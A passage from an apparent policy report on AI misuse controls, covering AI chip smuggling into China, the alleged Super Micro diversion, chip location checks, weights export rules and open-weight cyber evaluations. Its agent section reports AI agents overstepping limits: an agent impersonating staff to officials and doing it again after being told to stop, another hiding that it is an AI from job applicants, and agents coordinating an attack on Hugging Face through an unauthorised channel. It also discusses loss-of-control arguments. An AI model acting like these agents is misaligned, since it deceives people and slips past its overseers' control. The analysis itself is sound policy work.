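Russia, Pakistan and Libya had money and officials who could spend years on procurement. Russia and Pakistan also had a powerful supplier in China. Someone who wants to use an AI model for a private crime usually has none of this, though foreign companies that buy smuggled AI chips come closer. A lone criminal can't commission workshops on three continents or rely on a government to refuse an arrest. Controls that only delay a state could therefore stop a private buyer, if the harm needs many parts or a part that few companies can make.

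But higher prices discourage large buyers far more than small ones, and many private harms require only small quantities. If Russia paid a 50% premium on all $12.5 billion of its imports, the markup would account for about $4 billion of the bill. Someone who needs ten motors at $20 each could pay even the 300% premium for an extra $600.

Small purchases are also harder to detect. India's sudden trade with Russia showed up in national statistics, but an order for ten motors looks like a hobbyist's. A bank that examines unusual transfers to electronics dealers has no reason to stop an $800 card payment. The quantity of common drone parts that still reaches states despite these controls would be enough to supply a great many private attackers.

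The nuclear record is more encouraging about harms that depend on a part that is hard to make. Khan's designs and manuals were easy to copy, much like the weights of an open-weight model. Libya had the designs and a large budget but still had no rotors. A buyer with an AI model may similarly have good instructions but no way to get the essential component. The South African firm that failed to make the rotors had a customer but lacked the skill, so this protection will weaken if AI systems become good at teaching people to make such components.

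## AI chips sent to China: how many leaked and why checks failed

Advanced AI chips resemble centrifuge rotors in that few companies can make them, and a buyer who can't get them has no equally good substitute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, despite the US export controls, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's computing capacity for AI. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.)

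The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling added about a quarter to what China bought legally or made itself at the low end, and supplied more than all other sources combined at the high end.

### What the known allegations add up to

Epoch AI started with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. These alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

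Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity. Prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Epoch AI counts those servers as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. About 111,000 more come from chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but their absence doesn't prove that they are. The remaining ten cases range from about 10,000 chips to six, with the smallest involving a college student.

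Smugglers have admitted to much smaller quantities. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of those chips as having reached China.

### Estimating the chips nobody reported

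Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first counts chips leaving the legal supply chain. It reduces the alleged total, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, and then divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Since the median detection rate is about 25%, Epoch AI seems to count roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 as having reached China.

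The result depends heavily on the detection rate, as the table shows for those 130,000.

| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected, but estimates of the total depend on it. A detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Epoch AI gives the 90% range for this rate as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. The median is almost the same in both, so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

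The second method estimates chip sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers therefore advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so the total smuggled would be about 146,000 a year.

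The full simulation lets sales vary widely between dealers. It also allows for larger deals from April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results of the two methods. Both sets of results have a long upper tail, which pulls the combined median up to 660,000 even though the lower estimate gets more weight. Averaging also narrows the interval, but that is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods use several of the same cases and some of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

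### Earlier estimates and traced shipments

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated the number for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. The estimates differ more in computing capacity, at 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were older A100s. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

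Two of these three estimates draw on the third, from CNAS, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates may contain the same error.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, and two sellers could easily advertise the same server.

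C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked instead for individual transactions in trade and procurement records. In September it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. At that average price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain only about 450 chips.

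C4ADS's count is a tiny fraction of the estimates, but it doesn't refute them, because it includes only chips that the records explicitly mention. Chinese dealers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys. The records are better evidence of who buys the chips than of how many leaked. Most of the institutions that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and they hid the purchases inside larger contracts with obscure suppliers.

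### The alleged Super Micro scheme, from order to resale

The fullest account of how large numbers of chips could get past the checks comes from charges that federal prosecutors in New York announced in March 2026. They accused three people of conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company was not charged. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, as described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

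Brokers with customers in China told Liaw and Chang what those customers wanted. Liaw and Chang then had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for its own use. False documents naming Company-1 as the end user persuaded Super Micro to approve the sales. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

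Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a specific figure. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they held up shipments and began audits, according to the indictment summary in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

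For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but didn't work. They reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved to the dummies.

If the allegations are true, each check relied on a document, lease, auditor or sticker that the people under investigation could supply. Electricity use would have been harder to fake. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is 10,000 servers, which would draw roughly 100 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. An inspector could have asked to see the servers running or, if they were all in storage, why a cloud company would leave billions of dollars'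 worth of equipment idle while it lost value.

The goods had also allegedly left months before the inspectors came to see them. An inspection after delivery can lead to a prosecution and deter future buyers, but it doesn't recover chips that have already left.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

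Super Micro's chief executive has said the company was deceived. The company has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors are investigating. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

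### Seventeen months from inspection to blacklist

Officials seem to have suspected Megaspeed early but acted slowly. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025; in June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its premises with the Singaporean police. But the government didn't blacklist Megaspeed until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

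Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, the kind of letter officials had used to quickly stop sales of the H20. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both parties in Congress now want to know what the government told Nvidia. After an 11-hour interview on December 1, Representative Gregory Meeks said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In his prepared statement, Huang had said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips there. According to the committee's Republican majority, he did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

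A secret investigation can be a good reason to delay blacklisting a company, because the listing warns everyone involved. But at the rate alleged for Company-1 in the spring of 2025, a single front company could send more than $500 million worth of servers to China during a delay of a few weeks.

Checks can also fail because the seller doesn't know who owns the buyer. Since 2023, US rules have generally required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is in Singapore. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which helps sellers who know who owns the buyer. But C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as a web of people and companies that may have ties to China, and a sales department would struggle to trace it.

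### Small budgets and large profits

In 2024, the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which much of the alleged smuggling passed. CNAS put the bureau's whole budget at $191 million in 2025 and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The bureau had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. The White House asked for a total of $313 million for the following year, and Congress has since raised the budget.

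More money would pay for more inspections, but it would not make them reliable if inspectors accept a sticker as proof. CNAS also wants exporters to notify the bureau whenever controlled chips leave the country, cross another border or change owners. Officials could then look for buyers whose purchases far exceed their data-centre space, without waiting for a seller to become suspicious.

Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler who bought chips for $100 million and sold them for $150–200 million would gain $50–100 million before expenses. A one-in-four chance of a $200 million fine has an expected cost of $50 million, which would cancel the gain only if the chips sold for $150 million. A front company with no assets may pay nothing, so the threat of prison probably deters smuggling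 more than the fine does, at least among people the United States can arrest.

The Department of Justice said in November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. It also claimed that the Commerce Department's fines had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export cases, so it shows little about what chip smugglers pay. New cases continue to appear, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

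Paying whistleblowers may be the cheapest improvement. A scheme like the alleged one at Super Micro involves warehouse staff, drivers, brokers and accountants, any of whom might know that the servers are fake. CNAS recommends a programme like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty, or $20–60 million on a $200 million fine. Senators introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025.

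### Can a chip prove where it is?

Another proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted computer in a known place sends a message, and the chip replies with a code that it computes from a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from the nearest part of China, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would take about 20 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

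This would expose the dummy servers, since a non-working replica has no key and can't answer. It would be less useful in northern Vietnam, where a chip could cross into China without noticeably changing the delay. An owner might also disconnect a chip from the internet, so a missing reply would be a reason to send an inspector but not proof of smuggling. The method fails if someone extracts a chip's key and uses it in another device located where the chip is supposed to be.

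The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, with location signals and "periodic on-site audits" among the options. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that the owner can't prepare. The alleged hair-dryer episode strongly supports this objection.

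The bill also limits what the government could do with the information. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, the draft excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. A chip found in Shenzhen would therefore keep working. Officials would learn which chip was missing and could trace its buyer, which would help them stop the next delivery.

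The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. A prototype shows that tracking works when the chip's owner cooperates. Testers would have to try to defeat it to learn how well it withstands a smuggler with physical access to the chip.

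In November 2026, Congress was considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to add three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the final text is likely to become law. But location checks would do little about the chips already in China.

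### Renting chips abroad

Even a perfect location check would miss Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips from a cloud company in Malaysia and run a training job on them over the internet, while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. At the hearing on December 3, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

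Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented chips because it counts only hardware physically smuggled into China. Renting is generally legal under current US controls, provided the customer isn't on a sanctions list and the use isn't forbidden. Export controls developed around goods that cross borders, whereas renting a chip is a service. Rented computing therefore violates the condition that there be no way around the control, but it isn't leakage in the strict sense.

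Ten thousand H100s in Malaysia can do as much training in three months as ten thousand smuggled into China, and a Chinese customer can then download the finished weights. The total computing capacity available to Chinese developers must therefore be larger than Epoch AI's figure for China, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate by how much.

Renting leaves the supplier with some control. A cloud company can identify its customers, record how much computing they use and close their accounts, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled server. CNAS has published an article by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim arguing that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. This makes sense if the cloud company wants to enforce the rules, but much less if the company is a front working with the customers it is supposed to check.

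### Did the leaks make the controls futile?

There is a strong case that the controls are futile. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling supplied more than a third of China's total computing capacity. Chinese start-ups and dealers told reporters that getting controlled chips was straightforward. Newer chips leaked too. The Financial Times investigated the trade in mid-2025 and found that Nvidia's B200, one of the most powerful chips on the market, was the most sought-after and was widely available.

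Smuggled chips cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese developer who spends $1 billion on them gets what an American competitor could buy for $500–670 million. The smuggled chips made up about 3% of global AI computing capacity, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had by itself. They were also about a third of China's capacity, which means China had only around 9% of the world's total. Much of the smuggled stock went to separate buyers, some of whom ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips in one place.

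The share that leaked can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. On Epoch AI's figures, it had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it would otherwise have had 2.2 million, the controls reduced its capacity by about 14%. If it would have had 5 million, they reduced it by 62%, with exactly the same amount of smuggling. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that developers had no good substitute and would have bought many more if they could. (Some of the foreign chips they used were legal at the time.)

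The controls therefore probably limited the largest training projects, which need more chips than most smugglers can deliver. They do little to stop anyone who needs only a few chips, since a single eight-chip server can run many open-weight models.

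## When an AI obtains tools it was not given

People have to arrange the deals that get chips and centrifuges to forbidden buyers, but an AI agent can look for a missing tool itself. This most threatens the last of the five conditions, that there is no easy way around the control. Agents have already obtained a missing tool from its owner, found a person to do the job instead, and broken into systems that were closed to them.

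### Owners who hand over more access

Programmers quickly give an agent more access when doing so saves them work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people grew tired of the questions and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. They could instead run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage, but the sandbox took work to maintain. They could also turn off all the questions, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

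In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets the agent work for longer without asking, the default for many customers. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests anyway, and that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The 25% figure may overstate the benefit, since the most active programmers may have switched first. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because the requests they approved may have been harmless. A better test of carelessness, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends, is to plant an error and see whether the person notices.

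Anthropic also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, the change may have made the agent safer. But fewer people now see an action before it happens, much as in the second stage of Utah's acne pilot.

Owners also loosen their control as they gain experience, even when nobody tricks them into it. The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Operators with a legal duty to limit their own agents would face the same pressure to relax, and an inspector would find it hard to tell a careful approval from a careless one.

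### People who work for an AI

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let one agent run a shop in San Francisco and another run a café in Stockholm. The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). It advertised on the job site Indeed, held interviews by phone and offered some applicants work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if the applicant asked. Luna's stated reason was that disclosure would "likely deter good applicants". Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so a company is responsible for how they are treated.

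The café's agent, Mona, was told to work out the details itself and to ask for new tools if it needed them, according to Daily Sabah. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts. It also used its email account to write to the alcohol licensing office in the name of Andon employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after being told to stop, Mona did it again under a different colleague's name.

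Agents can also hire strangers for single tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets a program search for workers, post a job and put the payment in escrow until the work is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 listings from the site's first weeks. Programs posted 99 of them, rather than people using the website, though a person may have been directing the program. An account called "Clawdia" posted a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account, apparently a coding assistant's, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. The median price was $25 per worker.

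Most of these jobs were probably never done. The study's figures imply that workers had filled 0.8% or 2.4% of the places on offer, depending on which of its totals one uses. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's failed attempt to earn any money on the site. Rentahuman now also advertises larger projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May, almost all on RentAHuman. Nearly half asked for physical action, but only 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots. That may be an undercount, because in February the site had labelled the poster "human" on all 99 listings that came from programs. The labels also don't show whether a person was supervising. The two studies show that some agents can advertise for human help, but not that they can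 reliably get dangerous work done.

A site of this kind could screen its listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs of abuse such as bulk account creation and requests to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged all but one of them harmful. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings. Their figures also conflict, since the six kinds of abuse they describe add up to 35 listings, not 51. The rules also assess one listing at a time, so they would miss a harmful project split into tasks that each look harmless, much as a DNA company can miss a dangerous order split among suppliers.

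A law could instead make these sites identify whoever posts a job. This would cover most of the specialised trade for now, since YeckehZaare found two rival sites nearly empty. But Luna and Mona found their staff through ordinary job sites, and human labour is even harder to define as a controlled item than a small motor.

A worker, unlike a motor, can refuse a job or call the police. That safeguard is weak if the worker sees only one errand and doesn't know its purpose. In May, 31% of the listings asked workers to prove their identity, but workers had no reliable way to learn whether a person or a program was hiring them.

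### Systems that were closed to the agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated the several-day attack on Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents running in separate closed environments used an unauthorised message board.

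OpenAI's controls failed to keep its agents within the limits it had set, and the controls at Hugging Face, an outside party, failed to keep those agents out.

### Apollo's argument that control will fail

Much of the case for controlling tools rests on Stix and colleagues' advice to limit affordances and permissions, but they doubt that this will work for long. Limits make a system less useful, so a company or an army that keeps them may fall behind a rival that doesn't. More capable systems may also persuade people to lift the limits, or find ways around them that nobody foresaw.

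From these doubts they build a longer argument:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in ways that make them harder to control.
2. Profit and rivalry will lead people to give these systems more tools and permissions in more dangerous settings, or the systems will obtain them without help.
3. Eventually some system will have, or be able to get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability".
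4. Something will probably go wrong. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people didn't intend, or it may have a "pure malfunction", an error with some other cause. Solving misalignment would leave the second danger in place.
5. Most pathways from a state of vulnerability therefore lead to loss of control, and unless someone can guarantee that nothing will go wrong, "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

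The paper defines loss of control as anything from severe damage that people can contain with great difficulty to human extinction. An unwanted purchase of eggs is too minor to count. Of the 12 concrete scenarios found in the literature, eight involved damage that people could contain.

The evidence so far supports the first two premises fairly well. AI systems have become more capable, and owners have given the coding agents wider access without much persuasion. The third premise is plausible, although Stix and colleagues can't say when it will come true or which abilities it would require.

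### From "eventually" to "most pathways"

The step to the conclusion is much weaker. Any danger with a fixed annual probability will almost certainly happen eventually. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50% after 69 years, and at 0.1% it takes nearly 700. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues argue that every change to a system or its surroundings creates a new chance of disaster. They don't estimate that chance, though, and the conclusion depends on whether it shrinks over time.

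We can't work out the missing probabilities by counting pathways. If a diagram has one branch that ends safely and two that end badly, that doesn't mean a bad ending is twice as likely.

Another problem is what counts as something going wrong. The paper's example of a pure malfunction is a rare string of characters that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 give an answer about an unrelated word. Faults like that are common and nearly always harmless. If a state of vulnerability means that any fault would cause a catastrophe, then a catastrophe is likely to follow, but very few systems would be in such a state. If it means only that some particular fault would cause one, many more systems might qualify, but we can't infer much about how likely that fault is from how common faults are in general.

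Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard, which requires separate explanations for a first failure, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of any chance to recover. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. They add that AI capabilities can grow faster than people's means of control without causing a catastrophe, because existing safeguards may still have some margin.

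Stix and colleagues rely partly on caution instead of evidence. Since nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, they think society should assume that loss of control will eventually happen. This assumption may be a good rule for deciding where to deploy AI, but it isn't a forecast. They still want several layers of safeguards, including testing, monitoring and emergency plans, to keep a dangerous situation from turning into a disaster.

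### Checks that don't depend on the AI's obedience

Most of Apollo's doubts concern limits that an operator puts on its own agent. A bank or DNA supplier that refuses a transaction doesn't fall behind the operator's competitors by doing so. Outside companies also face commercial pressure, as the payment companies show, but they have less to gain from any one agent's freedom than its operator does.

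The Stockholm café provides a small piece of evidence. Mona, the café's AI agent, could apply online for a police permit to put tables outside because the service didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that many Swedish services use. The application included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back, according to the Andon Labs account quoted in Willison (2026). Mona eventually got the permit. A BankID check would presumably have stopped the agent at the start, unless an employee had logged in for it.

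The police noticed the mistake in the agent's sketch. The same agent also mistakenly ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A more capable agent would have sent a better sketch, so the case is weak evidence that human reviewers will notice agents in future.

Every dealing with an outsider still gives someone a chance to notice a harmful project. If the project needs ten such dealings, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 40%. With 20 dealings it is about 64%. As with controlled items needed together, the chance is lower if one good forgery satisfies everybody. An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time, for example by freezing an account or shutting down the agent.

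Outside checks are also somewhat less effective if punishment doesn't deter an AI. A check that stops half of all fraudsters and deters most of the rest may stop only half of the attempts by an agent acting without instructions. *Controlling AGI Risk*, a forum post, proposes many overlapping constraints throughout society to make up for this, but concedes that modifying every tool isn't practical or affordable at present. One reader objected that the proposal was too vague about who should do what.

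There is good evidence that an outside check can keep working when a model disobeys, but that doesn't mean the check can withstand an attack, as Hugging Face found. Checks that end with a person handing over a physical object are probably harder to defeat than checks that exist only in software, because an agent that breaks into a supplier's computers may still need someone to pack and deliver the goods. This is plausible but unproven, as is the idea that a series of ordinary suppliers would notice a capable agent before it had everything it needed.

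Researchers could test this by giving an agent a harmless project that requires purchases from several companies and counting how many of the companies notice something odd. Willison objects that the café experiment took up the time of police and suppliers who had not agreed to take part, so the companies in such a test should be volunteers. But volunteers would be expecting something, so they would seem more alert than they normally are.

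## The same tests applied to the model: weights, release and access

Controlling tools depends on thousands of suppliers noticing a bad customer, while controlling the model depends on the few companies that can build the strongest AI systems. One decision by such a company also covers everything people later do with its model. For example, a filter that a developer adds to block help with cyberattacks works the same way whether the user has a laboratory, a bank account or only a laptop.

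A government can regulate who may hold a copy of the weights, whether the developer may publish them, and who may send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. All of these controls have difficulty meeting the condition of need, because a harm requires one of the strongest models only until a more widely available model can do the same job. A biological attack, by contrast, will presumably still require DNA in ten years.

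### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put AI model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would review applications with a presumption of refusal. The rule also applied to many weights trained abroad, if the training used chips made with American technology.

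BIS said it was being so strict because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. It also said that further spread would be hard to stop, because ordinary computers can store, copy and send weights. One leaked copy of the weights contains the whole model, whereas Libya would still have been years from a bomb with 1% of its centrifuge parts.

An exception let companies from the United States and 18 allies store weights in most other countries if the site was secure enough. The rule, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required the operator to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to let out the whole file within six months had to go through a narrow interface that the operator had checked for ways to extract the model. For a 2.8-terabyte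 file, that speed is about 180 kilobytes a second, far more than one person needs to read a chatbot's answers.

The threshold was easy to apply because developers set a budget of operations before training begins. BIS called it a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. California's vetoed bill used the same number and had the same weakness with smaller models that "think" for longer.

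The exemption for open weights caused a bigger problem. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them online for the whole world, including China. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares this to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

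The exemption made sense for weights that were already public, because a licence can't undo their release. It is harder to defend for models that haven't been published. But American courts might strike down a ban on publishing them, since judges have treated published code as speech, as in Bernstein's encryption case.

Nobody found out how well the rule worked, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its duties were to begin, that it was rescinding the rule, and told enforcement staff to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Neither objection was specifically about weights. BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but in June 2026 Mayer Brown's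 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the administration's position as a policy of non-enforcement.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Once a developer has published weights, it can't recall them, repair a fault in other people's copies or see what anyone does with them. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers. If publication counts as leakage, the leakage is total, because everyone a restriction is meant to exclude can get the weights for free, and usually legally.

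How much this undermines control of closed models depends on how much better they are than open-weight models at dangerous tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared closed models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on cyberattacks. The table gives the results reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

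| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the results in the right-hand column.

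Retrying closes part of the gap. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. Someone with a downloaded model can retry as often as their chips allow, though a real target might notice the failures. Retrying seems less likely to help with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never achieved full control.

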